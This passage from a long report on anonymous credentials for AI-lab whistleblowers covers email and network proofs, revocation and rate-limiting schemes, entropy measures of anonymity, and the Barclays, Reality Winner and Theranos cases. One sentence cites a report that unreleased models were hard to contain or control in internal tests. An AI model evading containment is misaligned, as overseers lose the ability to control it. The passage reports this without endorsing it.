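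The lab keeps a copy of an ordinary email. But the tool's code is public, so if its lists follow a recognisable pattern, the lab's security team could search outgoing mail for them.

The verification server's operator would learn more than the employer does. The uploaded email contains the analyst's work address, which she can't remove without invalidating the DKIM signature, so she would be anonymous to the journalist who later saw her credential but not to the operator. A zero-knowledge proof made on her own computer could show that the email was genuine without revealing the address. According to mempirate, the website OpenBands already uses zkEmail, a tool for making such proofs, to let employees post their salaries anonymously.

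Some researchers want to remove the property of email that makes this possible. *KeyForge* (2019) describes the lasting proof of authorship as an unintended side effect of DKIM. This proof makes stolen emails more damaging because the thief can show they are genuine. WikiLeaks has used DKIM signatures to support the credibility of its material. *KeyForge* proposes a way to block spam and forged senders without leaving lasting proof. If mail providers adopted it, the grocery list method might stop working.

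### Using a site that has already checked your work address

LinkedIn and GitHub ask some users to confirm a work email address. If the analyst has done this on LinkedIn, she can log in at home, and Psst's browser plugin will prove that the page shows a verified address at the lab. The plugin hides the rest of the page and, according to the Applied Social Media Lab, doesn't collect her name.

The plugin uses an open-source program called TLSNotary. Mempirate explains that a proof of this kind always requires a trusted third party, although Trapp writes that the process happens entirely on the user's device. A browser and a website encrypt their messages with the same secret keys, so a hoaxer could invent a LinkedIn page and encrypt it as though LinkedIn had sent it. An outside server, called a notary, has to confirm what LinkedIn sent, and the journalist must trust the notary not to help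 hoaxers.

This method leaves nothing new in the employer's logs if the analyst uses her own device and connection. LinkedIn sees her visit a page on its site, which she may do every week. Former staff can also use it if they confirmed their work email address before they left, but the proof may then show only that someone once worked at the lab.

*Crypto-Book* (2014) proposed credentials based on social network accounts. It also proposed Crypto-Drop, an extension to SecureDrop that would let a source sign a document as an unnamed member of a group before submitting it. The journalist could check the signature, see who was in the group, and compare the document with earlier submissions under the same codename.

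### Using the company's network

Large companies often own well-known blocks of internet addresses. Apple, for example, has every address that begins with 17. A website can therefore tell that a visitor is on Apple's network, but Apple can usually see which sites people visit from there.

Psst's third prototype hides the visit through domain fronting. The analyst's browser opens an encrypted connection to an innocent-looking site on a content delivery network, a service that carries traffic for many websites. Inside that connection, her browser asks for Psst's verification server, and the delivery network forwards the request. The lab sees a connection to the innocent-looking site. Psst can tell that the request came from the lab's network and returns a signed token stating that an anonymous user was recently on that network.

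Psst never needs to learn her name. But the token proves less than a work email address, since visitors and contractors also use office networks, and smaller companies may not have their own block of IP addresses. Trapp reports that Psst's fieldwork found little risk of outsiders posing as insiders at large technology companies, government agencies and universities. She expects lawyers and journalists to filter out any false reports later. Even this weak check might have stopped the hoaxer who contacted Platformer, unless he had gotten onto the company's network.

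The method conflicts with SecureDrop's advice to stay off the employer's network, though the analyst could at least use her own phone.

Psst issues the credential in both the email and the network methods, so it could recognise an ordinary signed token when an employee used it. The network token would reveal little more than when she had connected. With the email credential, Psst could match a later report to her work address, unless Psst used a blind signature or a BBS credential.

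| Method | What it proves | Who could learn her identity | What record remains | Contractors | Former staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's token with Crescent | Whatever she discloses from the token | Nobody new | The employer's record of issuing the token | If the employer gave them one | Only until the token expires |
| StealthNote | An account at the lab's domain | Google knows who signed in | Google's login record, which the lab can probably see | If they have an account | No |
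| Grocery list | Use of a work address | The verification server | An email on the lab's mail server | If they have an address | No |
| LinkedIn or GitHub page | A work address that the site once checked | The site already knows its user | A visit to the site | If the site checked their address | Yes |
| Company network | Recent presence on the network | Nobody, if the connection stays hidden | A visit to an innocent-looking site | Yes, as can visitors | No |

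### Regulators, unions and law firms as issuers

An outside organisation could also check who works at the lab and issue the credentials itself. A union or professional body could ask its members for a payslip. A law firm could do the same for its clients, who might be more willing to trust it because lawyers have a duty of confidentiality. A regulator with suitable powers could require the lab to hand over its staff list, then send everyone on it a credential, which would make default issuance possible without the lab's consent. All of these could include contractors and former staff, with a field in the credential to distinguish them.

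Recipients would need to trust the issuer's checks. A careless union might give a credential to someone with a forged payslip, and a dishonest one could invent employees. The union could also use a special key to track one member, so an outside issuer's keys need the same checks as an employer's.

Outside issuers would learn who had enrolled, but they could divide the work as in the Privacy Pass architecture. A union could check employees' payslips while a second organisation signed the tokens, and neither would see the reports. The architecture assumes that separate organisations won't share their records, but leaves others to work out how to enforce this.

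It also warns against tokens that work at only one website, because whoever checks the user's identity can then tell where she plans to use her token. If a union issued credentials that only the EU AI Office accepted, it would know that anyone who asked for one was at least thinking about contacting that office. A credential accepted by regulators, newspapers and benefit providers would reveal much less.

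An observer learns little from someone's enrolment if nearly everyone enrols. Suppose the union's list leaks to the example lab, which compares it with the five people who opened the test result. The list would identify the analyst if none of her four colleagues were on it. If 60 of the 3,000 staff had enrolled, and those who opened the file were no more likely to enrol than anyone else, the chance of that would be 0.98⁴, or about 92%. If 2,400 had enrolled, the chance would be 0.2⁴, or about 0.2%.

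Few people would join a scheme only for whistleblowers, and those who did might look suspicious. A union could attract more people by offering the credential for something many employees want, such as an anonymous pay survey like OpenBands. The analyst could then have enrolled long before she had anything to report, and for the same reason as her colleagues.

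## How can a credential be revoked or limited without exposing its holder?

A lab or a recipient might want to stop someone from using a credential because she has left the company, because she is flooding the recipient with reports, or because an investigation has proved that she lied. An ordinary website would close her account in all three cases, but nobody can look up the account behind an anonymous credential, so each case needs a different method. Some of these methods create new ways to identify a reporter, particularly if her employer runs them.

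### Should a credential end when its holder leaves?

Companies cancel a badge on an employee's last day, but cancelling a credential then would exclude former employees, who are often the people who report safety concerns. The 2024 open letter asked for an anonymous process for both current and former employees, and Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI when he signed it. If the example lab dismissed the analyst for asking awkward questions, she would lose her credential when she had most reason to contact a regulator.

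A credential that says "employed during 2026" avoids this problem because it stays true after she leaves. The issuer would give one to every employee in January and to each new employee on their first day, all under the same key. If 400 people joined the example lab during the year, 3,400 people would hold one by December, including those who had left.

The regulator would learn slightly less from such a proof, since someone who left in January might know nothing about a test in November. Quarterly credentials would be more precise but would have fewer holders. The analyst should also prove only one year at a time. If she proved that she had worked there every year from 2023 to 2026, she would be hidden only among people who had also worked there in all four years.

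A lab might still need to cancel individual credentials. In *An Analysis of Revocation Schemes for Verifiable Credentials*, Plasencia and Watanabe list stolen keys and outdated information among the reasons for revocation. A thief who copied the analyst's credential could pose as a lab insider for as long as recipients accepted it.

### Cancelling individual credentials

#### Short-lived credentials

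The simplest method is to issue credentials that expire soon and stop renewing the ones that should end. Monthly renewal for 3,000 staff would take 36,000 signatures a year, which a computer could easily produce. Recipients would only need to check the date. A stolen credential would keep working until the end of the month.

Everyone's phone should renew its credential automatically on the same day, because a renewal request made shortly before a report would stand out. The lab could also refuse to renew one person's credential, and former staff would lose theirs within a month unless an outside issuer took over renewals.

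#### Status lists

An issuer can instead publish a list of cancelled credentials. In the standard version, each credential has a numbered place in a long string of zeros, and the issuer cancels it by changing its zero to a one. If the analyst revealed her number so that the regulator could look it up, anyone could link her reports. *CRSet* (2025) points out that the list also reveals every revocation an issuer makes, so outsiders could watch the example lab's staff turnover. These lists protect privacy by mixing many people together, and Plasencia and Watanabe give 100,000 credentials as an example of a large enough list, while the example lab has 3,000.

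#### Accumulators

An accumulator compresses a set of numbers into one short value and lets each person prove that her number is in the set. Josh Benaloh and Michael de Mare devised accumulators, and in 2002 Camenisch and Lysyanskaya added a way to remove members, according to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-of-Identity* (2019).

In the RSA form, every credential contains a different prime number. A manager publishes a starting value g and a number N, which is the product of two large secret primes. It then computes

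A = g^(y₁ · y₂ · … · yₙ) mod N

where y₁ to yₙ are the primes in all the valid credentials. The analyst also gets a membership witness, w, which is the same calculation with her own prime left out. Raising w to the power of her prime, y, puts the missing factor back:

w^y = A mod N.

Her phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the regulator that it has a w and y that satisfy this equation, and that y is in her signed credential, without revealing either number.

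Suppose there are only three members, whose primes are 3, 5 and 7, and g is 2. This example leaves out the division by N to make the arithmetic easier to follow. Since 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, A is 2¹⁰⁵. The analyst's prime is 3, so her witness is 2³⁵, and cubing it gives 2¹⁰⁵.

When the colleague with the prime 5 leaves, the manager takes out his prime and publishes a new value, 2²¹. The analyst's old witness no longer works, because its cube is still 2¹⁰⁵. *ORIGAMI* (2023) gives the formula for updating it. Her phone finds two whole numbers, a and b, for which 3a + 5b = 1, such as a = 2 and b = −1. It then computes

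new witness = (old witness)^b · (new A)^a = 2⁻³⁵ · 2⁴² = 2⁷.

The cube of 2⁷ is 2²¹, so she can prove her membership again. Her former colleague can't update his witness this way, because no whole numbers a and b satisfy 5a + 5b = 1. He would have to find a fifth root of the new value mod N, which is practically impossible for anyone who doesn't know the two secret primes whose product is N. The manager knows them, so it could create witnesses for people who aren't in the set.

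Accumulators need little computing time or data. Plasencia and Watanabe give rough figures for an RSA accumulator on a desktop computer: 12 milliseconds to make a proof and 14 to check it. Each update takes about 300 bytes, so 300 departures a year would add up to about 90 KB. They consider newer accumulators based on elliptic curves to be faster, and one of these needs no updates when somebody joins.

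The analyst's phone should download the updates on a regular schedule. If it had been off for a month, it would make its proof with an old value of A, and the regulator could see which value she had used.

The EU has added anonymous credentials to the technical specifications of its digital identity wallet and singled out four constructions for private revocation, some of them accumulators. Flamini, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) tested all four in *Comparing Privacy-Preserving Revocation for the EUDI Wallet*, running the holder's and verifier's steps on a smartphone, and found that none was best in every respect.

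#### Revocation lists that expose old reports

With verifier-local revocation, holders do not have to update anything. The issuer sends recipients a token for each revoked credential, and the recipients check every incoming proof against these tokens.

But they can also test the proofs they already have. Suppose the analyst sends reports in March and June and leaves the lab in September. If the lab then issues a token for her credential, the regulator can see that both reports match it. The lab knows whose token it is, so if it obtained the regulator's files, it could identify her as the author of both.

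A scheme has backward unlinkability if cancelling a credential doesn't link its earlier uses. Many schemes achieve this by dividing time into slots, with different tokens for each. *LARA* (Correia, Santos and Rodrigues, 2025) instead issues a new random number with every revocation list. To authenticate, the holder signs that number with one of her pseudonymous keys. The list contains scrambled versions of the signatures that cancelled keys would produce for this number, so it doesn't match signatures made for earlier lists.

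The holder also sees the list before she reveals anything and can stop if she is on it. Without this check, a dishonest recipient could secretly cancel her credential, keep accepting her messages, and link them all.

LARA is designed for systems such as vehicle networks and has a central authority that knows every user's real identity. Correia and colleagues assume that this authority never colludes with the verifiers. At the example lab, the natural authority would be the personnel department, which might collude with them.

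### Limiting how much one person can send

A regulator can prevent floods without knowing who is sending the messages by requiring a scope tag with each report. The tag is a value that the analyst's phone calculates from a secret in her credential and a context, or scope, named by the regulator. Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat (2025), in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, write it as

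tag = PRF_secret(scope, index)

The PRF, or pseudorandom function, scrambles the scope and the index into a tag, using the secret as a key. The same inputs always give the same tag, and different inputs give tags that look unrelated. The phone also proves in zero knowledge that the secret belongs to a valid credential and that it calculated the tag correctly.

The range of allowed indices limits how many reports a holder can send within a scope. Suppose the scope is "reports to the AI Office, December 2026" and the regulator allows indices from 1 to 3. The analyst can send three reports that month with three different tags, and nobody can tell that they came from the same person. A fourth would have to repeat a tag, so the regulator would reject it. Her phone can prove that each report's index is between 1 and 3 without revealing the index.

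The scope can also be a case number with a single index, so that every message the analyst sends about that case carries the same tag. She could use that tag to answer questions or to collect the monthly updates that California requires. A recipient that wanted only one report per person about a particular model could use the model's name as the scope, but the analyst would then need a case tag to add anything she had forgotten.

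The phone must check that the scope belongs to the recipient asking for it. Otherwise a newspaper could request the tag that the analyst gave the regulator and find out that the same person had contacted both. The issuer must also make sure that each employee has only one secret, without learning what it is. Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that the holder put the secret in a commitment, a kind of sealed value that the issuer signs without opening.

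Scope tags weaken the everlasting privacy of BBS presentations, because anyone who got the secret from the analyst's phone could recalculate her tags for every known scope and search old files for them. In the elliptic-curve version, a quantum computer could work out the secret from a single tag. The researchers also describe a version based on HMAC, a standard hashing method, which should resist quantum computers much better but needs a more general zero-knowledge proof.

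### Blocking abusers without identifying them

A limit of three reports a month still lets a persistent liar send 36 false reports a year. Anonymous blocklisting lets a recipient ban the sender of a particular message without knowing who it was.

In BLAC, an early system, each message comes with a ticket that the sender's device calculates from the sender's secret. If a message is abusive, the recipient puts its ticket on a public blocklist. From then on, every sender must prove in zero knowledge that none of the listed tickets came from their secret. The abuser can't do this, so they can no longer send messages, but nobody learns their name.

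BLAC becomes slow as the blocklist grows, because both sides have to work through every ticket. *SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) greatly reduced the server's work. But according to *ShadowBlock* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), removing a single entry from a SNARKBlock list forces all the remaining users to make new proofs. That would be a drawback for safety reports, because a regulator might need to lift a ban if the allegation that led to it later turned out to be true. ShadowBlock uses an accumulator so that removing an entry takes little computation.

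*zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that allows milder penalties, such as a temporary ban or a lower reputation score. The user's device holds her record and gives the recipient a ticket with each message. To penalise her, the recipient posts the ticket and an encrypted penalty on a public bulletin board. Before she can write again, her device must prove that it has checked the board recently and applied any penalties.

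On a desktop computer, proving that a user was in good standing took about 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, and checking one outstanding ticket took 0.5 to 1 second. The server needed 2.8 milliseconds to verify each proof and could handle 268 requests a second, while Wikipedia receives about 18 edits a second. The published code is only for testing performance, and *Artiifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025) warns against using it for real communications.

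This approach has a serious drawback for whistleblowers. The analyst's phone has to keep her tickets until they expire, and anyone who seized the phone could use them to identify her messages. Shih and colleagues suggest that tickets could expire after 24 hours and warn that the system may not suit extremely sensitive uses. A day might be enough for a forum moderator, but the AI Office may need up to six months to report the outcome of an investigation. If the office wanted to penalise people for reports it had proved false, the analyst's phone might have to keep her tickets for that long.

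A dishonest server could also show one holder a blocklist that bans everyone else, so any proof that matched that list would have to be hers. To prevent this, users need to confirm that they all have the same blocklist, just as they do with the issuer key.

| Method | Main use | Approximate cost | Main danger to the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly renewal | Departures | 36,000 signatures a year for 3,000 staff | The issuer can refuse to renew her credential |
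| RSA accumulator | Departures and theft | 12 ms to make a proof, 14 ms to check it | The manager can cancel credentials selectively |
| Verifier-local list | Departures and theft | One test per cancelled credential for each report | The list may link her old reports |
| Scope tag | Floods | One extra value and a longer proof | Anyone with her secret can recognise her tags |
| zk-promises | Abuse | 0.3 to 1 second for the sender, 2.8 ms for the server | Her phone keeps a list of recent reports |

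Scope tags would probably be enough for the example lab. Each employee could send only a few reports, and the regulator could ignore further messages in a case it had found baseless.

### OONI's credentials for anonymous volunteers

A recent deployment at the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) faces a similar problem. Volunteers around the world run an app that tests whether they can reach certain websites, and OONI publishes the results as evidence of censorship. A government could submit false results to discredit the project, but if OONI gave each volunteer a permanent identifier to prevent this, anyone could use the public data to track a volunteer from home to work.

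OONI announced its anonymous credential system in February 2026 and was putting it into production by July. OONI explains that each credential contains a secret, the date range in which the app first registered, and the number of results the app has submitted. The app multiplies the secret by a value for the current network to produce a pseudonym, which works like a scope tag. A volunteer therefore has one pseudonym on her home network and another at work, and nobody can link the two.

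Each time the app submits a result, it proves that its age and count fall within certain ranges, without revealing the exact numbers. OONI's server then issues an updated credential with the count increased by one, without seeing the count.

If false results start arriving from one network, OONI can require apps on that network to be at least a year old and to have submitted at least 1,000 results. It can also ban a pseudonym, but the ban would not apply if the volunteer moved to another network. OONI's *From Heuristics to Anonymous Credentials* accepts the inability to target one person precisely as a trade-off for anonymity.

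OONI also looked for false data before it introduced the credentials. In a month of about 34 million results, 0.82% had suspicious timestamps. Many of these came from one network in Venezuela, where a local partner had accidentally set devices to the wrong time zone. So OONI wants a person to review suspicious results before it blocks anyone. A regulator should do the same with suspicious reports, since an employee who misreads a test result can appear to be lying.

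OONI uses broad ranges, such as "more than six months", because an exact registration time could identify one app. It also warns that moving from one range to the next can identify someone. Suppose the analyst proves in May that she has worked at the lab for less than a year, and in June, in the same case, for more than a year. The lab would know that she joined about a year earlier, which might be true of only one person on her team.

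### Should anyone be able to open an identity?

Some schemes, including many group signatures, let an authority open a report and learn who sent it. This would deter false reports and help the people they hurt. If someone falsely accused a colleague of hiding a dangerous test result, a ban would stop the accuser from sending more reports, but it would not compensate the colleague or let the lab discipline the accuser for lying.

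A subpoena, a breach or political pressure could expose honest reporters too. The analyst would have to decide whether to report without knowing whether someone might later call an honest mistake malicious, and her employer would have a strong incentive to call it that.

Correia and colleagues point to Nymble, which splits the power to identify a user between an organisation that knows each user's identity and an independent one that provides the pseudonyms. Neither can identify a user alone, although a court with authority over both could order them to cooperate. Shih and colleagues design penalties that don't require anyone to have this power.

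The case for opening therefore depends on how much harm a false report can do before anyone checks it. A regulator investigates in private, so a false report mostly wastes the regulator's time, and scope tags limit how much time one person can waste. An anonymous message board for all 3,000 staff is riskier, because an accusation could ruin someone's reputation within an hour. But moderators could review messages before posting them, which would prevent more of the harm than identifying the author afterwards. For reports to a regulator, the danger that opening poses to honest reporters seems to outweigh its benefits.

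### Identifying a reporter through selective revocation

An employer that can cancel credentials may not need the power to open them. Suppose that the analyst uses the example lab's own anonymous channel and has proved that she is on the evaluations team. She returns each month for an update, and each time the channel asks her to prove again that her credential is valid. The lab can then find her among the 12 members of the team:

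1. In January it cancels six of the team's credentials. Her next message still verifies, so she must be one of the other six.
2. In February it cancels three of those six. Her message verifies again, which leaves three people.
3. In March it cancels one of the three, and her message verifies, which leaves two.
4. In April it cancels one of the two. Her message verifies, so the lab knows who she is.

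Her credential never fails, so she gets no warning. If it had failed in any round, the lab would have known that hers was among the credentials it had just cancelled. It could then have restored half of those, blamed a technical fault, and continued. Each round roughly halves the number of suspects, so the lab needs at most four rounds to identify one person among 12. It would need at most three for the five people who opened the test result, and at most 12 for all 3,000 staff, which is a year of monthly updates.

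The zero-knowledge proofs work as designed throughout this attack. The lab learns only whether a credential is valid, but it has chosen which credentials are valid. In *Wispy*, Shroyer notes a similar weakness in a system for anonymous messages in workplace group chats, where a malicious moderator could ban honest users to learn more about those who remain.

The attack requires the lab to know that the messages come from the same person and to find out whether each one passes verification. The first condition is easy to meet, since a conversation needs a case tag or an inbox. The second is harder to meet if the analyst writes to an outside regulator. But a newspaper could accidentally reveal the result by reporting that it had "confirmed again this week" that its source was a current employee.

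Ordinary departures leak information in the same way, but more slowly. If a team member leaves and the analyst's next message still verifies, the lab can rule that person out. If one of the 12 left every three months, eight suspects would remain after a year. The risk is greatest when the analyst herself leaves. If her messages stop verifying on 3 April and only one team member left that day, the lab has identified her without trying.

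#### Defences

Fixed revocation dates slow the attack. If the lab could cancel credentials only on 1 January and 1 July, four rounds would take at least eighteen months. Everyone who left in the same half-year would also lose their credentials at the same time, although this protects the analyst only if another suspect left during those months. Credentials for "employed during 2026" that nobody can cancel would stop the attack completely, but stolen ones would also stay valid.

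A public log would make selective revocation easier to detect. In the example above, the lab cancels the credentials of all 11 of the analyst's teammates. They would probably notice and ask why if their phones regularly checked the log and warned them. An outside monitor could also compare the number of revocations with the number of departures. To avoid revealing who has left, the log should publish only totals for each fixed date and the data phones need to check their own status.

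It would be safer still to have an independent body control revocation instead of the employer. The lab could send it a request with a reason, and the body would refuse to cancel half a team's credentials at once. *Do You Need a Receipt?* (Edalatnejad, Faust et al., 2026) describes a system that divides this job among several servers. A holder can get a certificate that her credential is still valid without the servers learning which credential she asked about. The prototype took less than a second with more than a billion credentials, and a million requests cost $2.50 per server. Having all 3,000 employees' phones check once a day would cost less than $3 per server a year, and would also hide the timing of the analyst's report.

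The simplest defence is for the recipient to check the credential only once, with the analyst's first message, and to rely on a codename or case tag after that. Because she never has to prove again that her credential is valid, the lab learns nothing more about her by cancelling credentials later. If the lab had cancelled six of the team's credentials before she first wrote, it would still learn that she was one of the other six, but it could not narrow the group further by cancelling more.

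## How much anonymity is left in a small team?

A credential can hide the analyst among the example lab's 3,000 staff, but only five people had opened the test result. If the lab learns what she reported, her anonymity depends on how evenly the lab divides its suspicion among those five.

### Measuring anonymity in bits

In 2002, two groups of researchers independently proposed measuring anonymity with entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses how uncertain someone is. Serjantov and Danezis, in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, start with the probability that an observer gives each suspect. If these probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

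H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is measured in bits, and each bit is roughly one yes-or-no question that would rule out half of the suspects. The entropy is zero when the observer is certain, and log₂ n when n suspects are equally likely. If suspicion is spread equally, the entropy is 11.6 bits for all 3,000 staff, 3.6 bits for the 12 people on the evaluations team, and 2.3 bits for five people. Narrowing the suspects to five with the access log for the test result would therefore give the lab about 9 of the 11.6 bits it needs to identify the analyst.

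Raising 2 to the power of the entropy turns it back into a number of people, the effective anonymity set size. This is the number of equally likely suspects that would leave the observer just as uncertain. (Serjantov and Danezis use "effective size" for the entropy itself.)

The second paper, *Towards measuring anonymity* (Díaz, Seys and colleagues, 2002), divides the entropy by its maximum for the same number of suspects. The resulting score runs from 0 to 1 and is useful for comparing networks of different sizes, but it would mislead someone in a small team. Five equally likely suspects score a perfect 1, and so do two or 3,000. The paper tentatively suggests 0.8 as an acceptable minimum, which two suspects with probabilities of 25% and 75% would meet.

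Díaz and colleagues also stress that any result holds only for a particular attacker. The analyst might have 11.6 bits of anonymity against the regulator but at most 2.3 against her employer, which has the access log. They were measuring what an attacker could learn from a network connection, but the same arithmetic applies to the content of a message.

### When one of the five has already complained

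Suppose that one of the five had told a manager that the lab ought to disclose the result. If the lab thinks this makes her six times as likely as any of the others to have reported it, her probability is 6/10, or 0.6, and each of the others has 0.1. The entropy is

0.6 × 0.737 + 4 × 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.77 bits,

which gives an effective set size of 3.4.

| Suspects | Entropy | Effective set size | Highest probability |
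|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 staff, equally likely | 11.6 bits | 3,000 | 0.03% |
| Safety department of 120, equally likely | 6.9 bits | 120 | 0.8% |
| Evaluations team of 12, equally likely | 3.6 bits | 12 | 8.3% |
| Five people, equally likely | 2.3 bits | 5 | 20% |
| Five people, one of whom had complained | 1.77 bits | 3.4 | 60% |

If the analyst is the one who complained, an effective set size of 3.4 makes her look safer than she is, because the lab has a 60% chance of being right if it accuses her. If she is one of the four who kept quiet, the lab suspects her with only 10% probability, yet the entropy is the same. Entropy is an average over all the suspects, so it doesn't measure the risk to her in particular.

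*Measuring Anonymity Revisited*, by Tóth, Hornák and Vajda, gives a more extreme comparison. In one system, 20 people are equally likely to have sent a message. In another, one suspect has a 50% probability of being the sender and 100 others have 0.5% each. Both systems have an entropy of 4.3 bits, but an observer who always accuses the most likely suspect will be right 5% of the time in the first and half the time in the second.

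An employer can act without being certain who filed a report. Most OpenAI staff work "at will", Transformer noted, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and they could lose lucrative future payouts. A lab that was 60% sure the analyst had filed the report could also leave her out of meetings or move her to another project without mentioning the report.

Tóth and colleagues therefore recommend that users set a limit on the highest probability. If the analyst would accept at most a 10% chance that an accusation against her was right, she would need at least ten plausible suspects. With only five, at least one would have a probability of 20% or more. The 10% limit also guarantees at least 3.3 bits of entropy, but one suspect can still have a high probability when entropy is high.

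Entropy can rise as the lab learns more. *Does Additional Information Always Reduce Anonymity?* (Diaz, Troncoso and Danezis, 2007) points out that new information lowers entropy only on average. Suppose the lab discovers that the colleague who complained could not have sent the report because he was in hospital. The other four now have a probability of 25% each, and the entropy rises from 1.77 to 2 bits. But if the analyst is one of those four, she is worse off, because the lab's suspicion of her has risen from 10% to 25%.

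### Two reports by one person

Now suppose the analyst sends a second report, saying that the lab lowered a test's pass mark. Six people knew about that, and she is the only one of them who also opened the concealed test result. If the lab can tell the two reports came from the same person, it has one suspect and the entropy is zero.

If the analyst's presentations are unlinkable, the lab has five suspects for one report and six for the other, or ten people in all. If the lab is sure that two different people wrote the reports and has no other evidence, there are 29 possible pairs of authors. The analyst is in nine of them, so the chance that she wrote one of the reports is 31%. For each of the other four people who opened the test result, it is 21%. She still stands out a little because she is a suspect for both reports.

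This protection depends on the lab not guessing that the same person wrote the reports. If the lab thinks there is an even chance that one person did, the probability that the analyst wrote at least one report rises to 66%. The lab might suspect a common author because the reports arrived close together, made similar allegations or sounded alike. An unlinkable credential removes the mathematical proof of a common author but doesn't hide these clues.

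### How investigators narrowed the search in three cases

#### Barclays

James Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, made such a guess in 2016. That June, a Barclays board member received a letter signed "John Q. Public", from someone claiming to be a long-term shareholder. The letter raised concerns about a man the bank had hired, including personal matters that Staley had allegedly helped to deal with at a previous employer. Three days later, an office in New York received an anonymous letter with similar concerns, apparently from a group of Barclays employees.

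The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, described Staley's response in its *Final Notice* (2018). He thought the same people had probably sent both letters and that they were outsiders who had worked with him and the new employee before. He left the second letter alone because the bank's whistleblowing policy might protect whoever wrote it, but he asked the security department to find out who had written the first. The next day, senior colleagues advised him to stop, and he did. He restarted the search in July after misunderstanding an update from the compliance department.

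The security department sent the envelope to a colleague in the United States, whose contacts found out when and where someone had bought the postage and how much it cost. The department tried but failed to get video of the purchase, and it told Staley in August that it couldn't identify the author.

The PRA fined Staley £321,230. It noted that trying to identify the first author could also have exposed the second, because their allegations were so similar. The BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach* reports that a New York regulator fined the bank $15 million and gave a slightly different account, in which Staley had tried to find the writer of both letters.

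Staley assumed that the policy didn't cover the first letter because its author didn't claim to be an employee. The bank's whistleblowing team treated internal and external reports alike, partly because it was hard to tell whether an anonymous report came from inside the bank. If the author was an employee, a credential would have proved it, which might have made a difference, but Staley would also have known to look for the author inside the bank.

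#### Reality Winner

In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor at a US government agency's facility in Georgia, mailed a classified report to a news outlet. The outlet gave the agency a copy when asking about an upcoming story. The pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. The agency checked its records and found that six people had printed the report, according to the FBI agent Justin Garrick's *Application for a Search Warrant* (2017).

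Six equally likely suspects amount to 2.6 bits of anonymity. The agency then examined the desk computers of all six and found that only Winner had been in email contact with the outlet. Those emails were harmless and had nothing to do with the leak. She sent them on 30 and 31 March, more than a month before the date of the classified report, and appeared to be asking for transcripts of a podcast.

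Other evidence pointed to Winner. She had searched for the report and printed it on 9 May, although it was unrelated to her job, and had printed no other intelligence report that month. The outlet's reporter had also asked a contractor he knew to check whether the documents were genuine, and mentioned that they had been posted from Augusta, Georgia, where Winner lived. The contractor thought they were fake but told the agency about the conversation. Garrick spoke to Winner at her home on 3 June, two days after the agency notified the FBI, and wrote in *Criminal Complaint* (2017) that she admitted sending the report.

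A credential would not have protected her. She had used the post, so there was no online submission to trace, and the investigators relied on printing records, old emails and the recipient's own enquiries.

#### Theranos

Tyler Shultz worked at Theranos, a blood-testing company whose technology didn't work as it claimed. In 2014 he complained under an alias to the New York officials who ran a testing programme in which the company took part, according to Longreads' *Theranos Whistleblower Shook the Company and His Family* (2016). But he had also made the same allegations in his own name to the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes. His email to her on 11 April that year alleged that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed quality-control checks, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*.

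Theranos later accused Shultz of leaking trade secrets, according to KQED. These accounts don't show how the company came to suspect him, so something other than the email may have given him away. But anyone at Theranos who read the complaint to New York and remembered the email would have thought of him first.

Shultz called it an "open secret" inside the company that the technology didn't exist, NPR (2022) reported, but the number of people who knew might not have helped him much to stay anonymous. He kept raising the matter with executives, and Holmes began to avoid him, according to Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story*. He may have been like the sender in Tóth and colleagues' second system, who is still the obvious suspect among a hundred others.

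### What an AI lab can find out

The analyst can't accurately calculate her own anonymity. She knows her team has 12 members and may assume they have all read the test result, but only the lab can see that five people opened it. AI companies don't usually publish the size of their teams or the number of people with access to a project, so an outside adviser couldn't calculate it for her either.

Some of the most important safety concerns are likely to involve restricted work. Madison Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that insiders described them as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. If only 40 people could use such a model, a detailed account of its behaviour would leave the lab with at most 40 suspects (5.3 bits of anonymity)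 before it checked any logs. An internal investigation of a safety incident might involve even fewer people.

#### Comparing several access lists

An employer can also compare the access lists for several disclosures. Suppose three news stories each contain a fact that 300 of the example lab's 3,000 staff could have looked up. If access were random, an innocent employee would have a one in ten chance of being on each list and a one in a thousand chance of being on all three. If the same person was behind all three stories, that person and about three innocent people would be on all three lists. In practice more names would overlap, since people in the same department tend to read the same files.

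This is the common-author guess again, and software makes it easy to try. The special version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team reportedly uses to trace leaks could in principle do this for every story about the company. If the stories actually had different sources, the people on all three lists might not include any of them.

#### Earlier objections

A journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers writes in Transformer that whistleblowers usually raise concerns informally, generally more than once, and that almost all then try an official channel before going to the press or to legislators. By then, their employer may have a written list of the people who objected.

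According to the same December 2025 article, OpenAI's official channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. An employee who used such a channel under her own name and later wrote anonymously to a regulator would be relying on the company's lawyers not to connect the two reports.

She still has good reason to raise concerns at work. Doing so may get the problem fixed, and a dated email is useful evidence if she ever has to prove retaliation. But she should decide early whether she might later want to report anonymously, because her first named complaint can take away more anonymity than any credential could restore.

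#### What the credential adds to the lab's knowledge

In a small team, the analyst may lose less anonymity than it seems by proving more with her credential. If all five people who opened the test result are on the evaluations team, the lab learns nothing from a proof that she is on that team that it couldn't work out from the content of her report. But if one of the five is a director from another department, the lab could use the same proof to rule him out, leaving four suspects. The analyst can't be sure which situation she is in unless she knows who else opened the test result.

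### When many people know and many object

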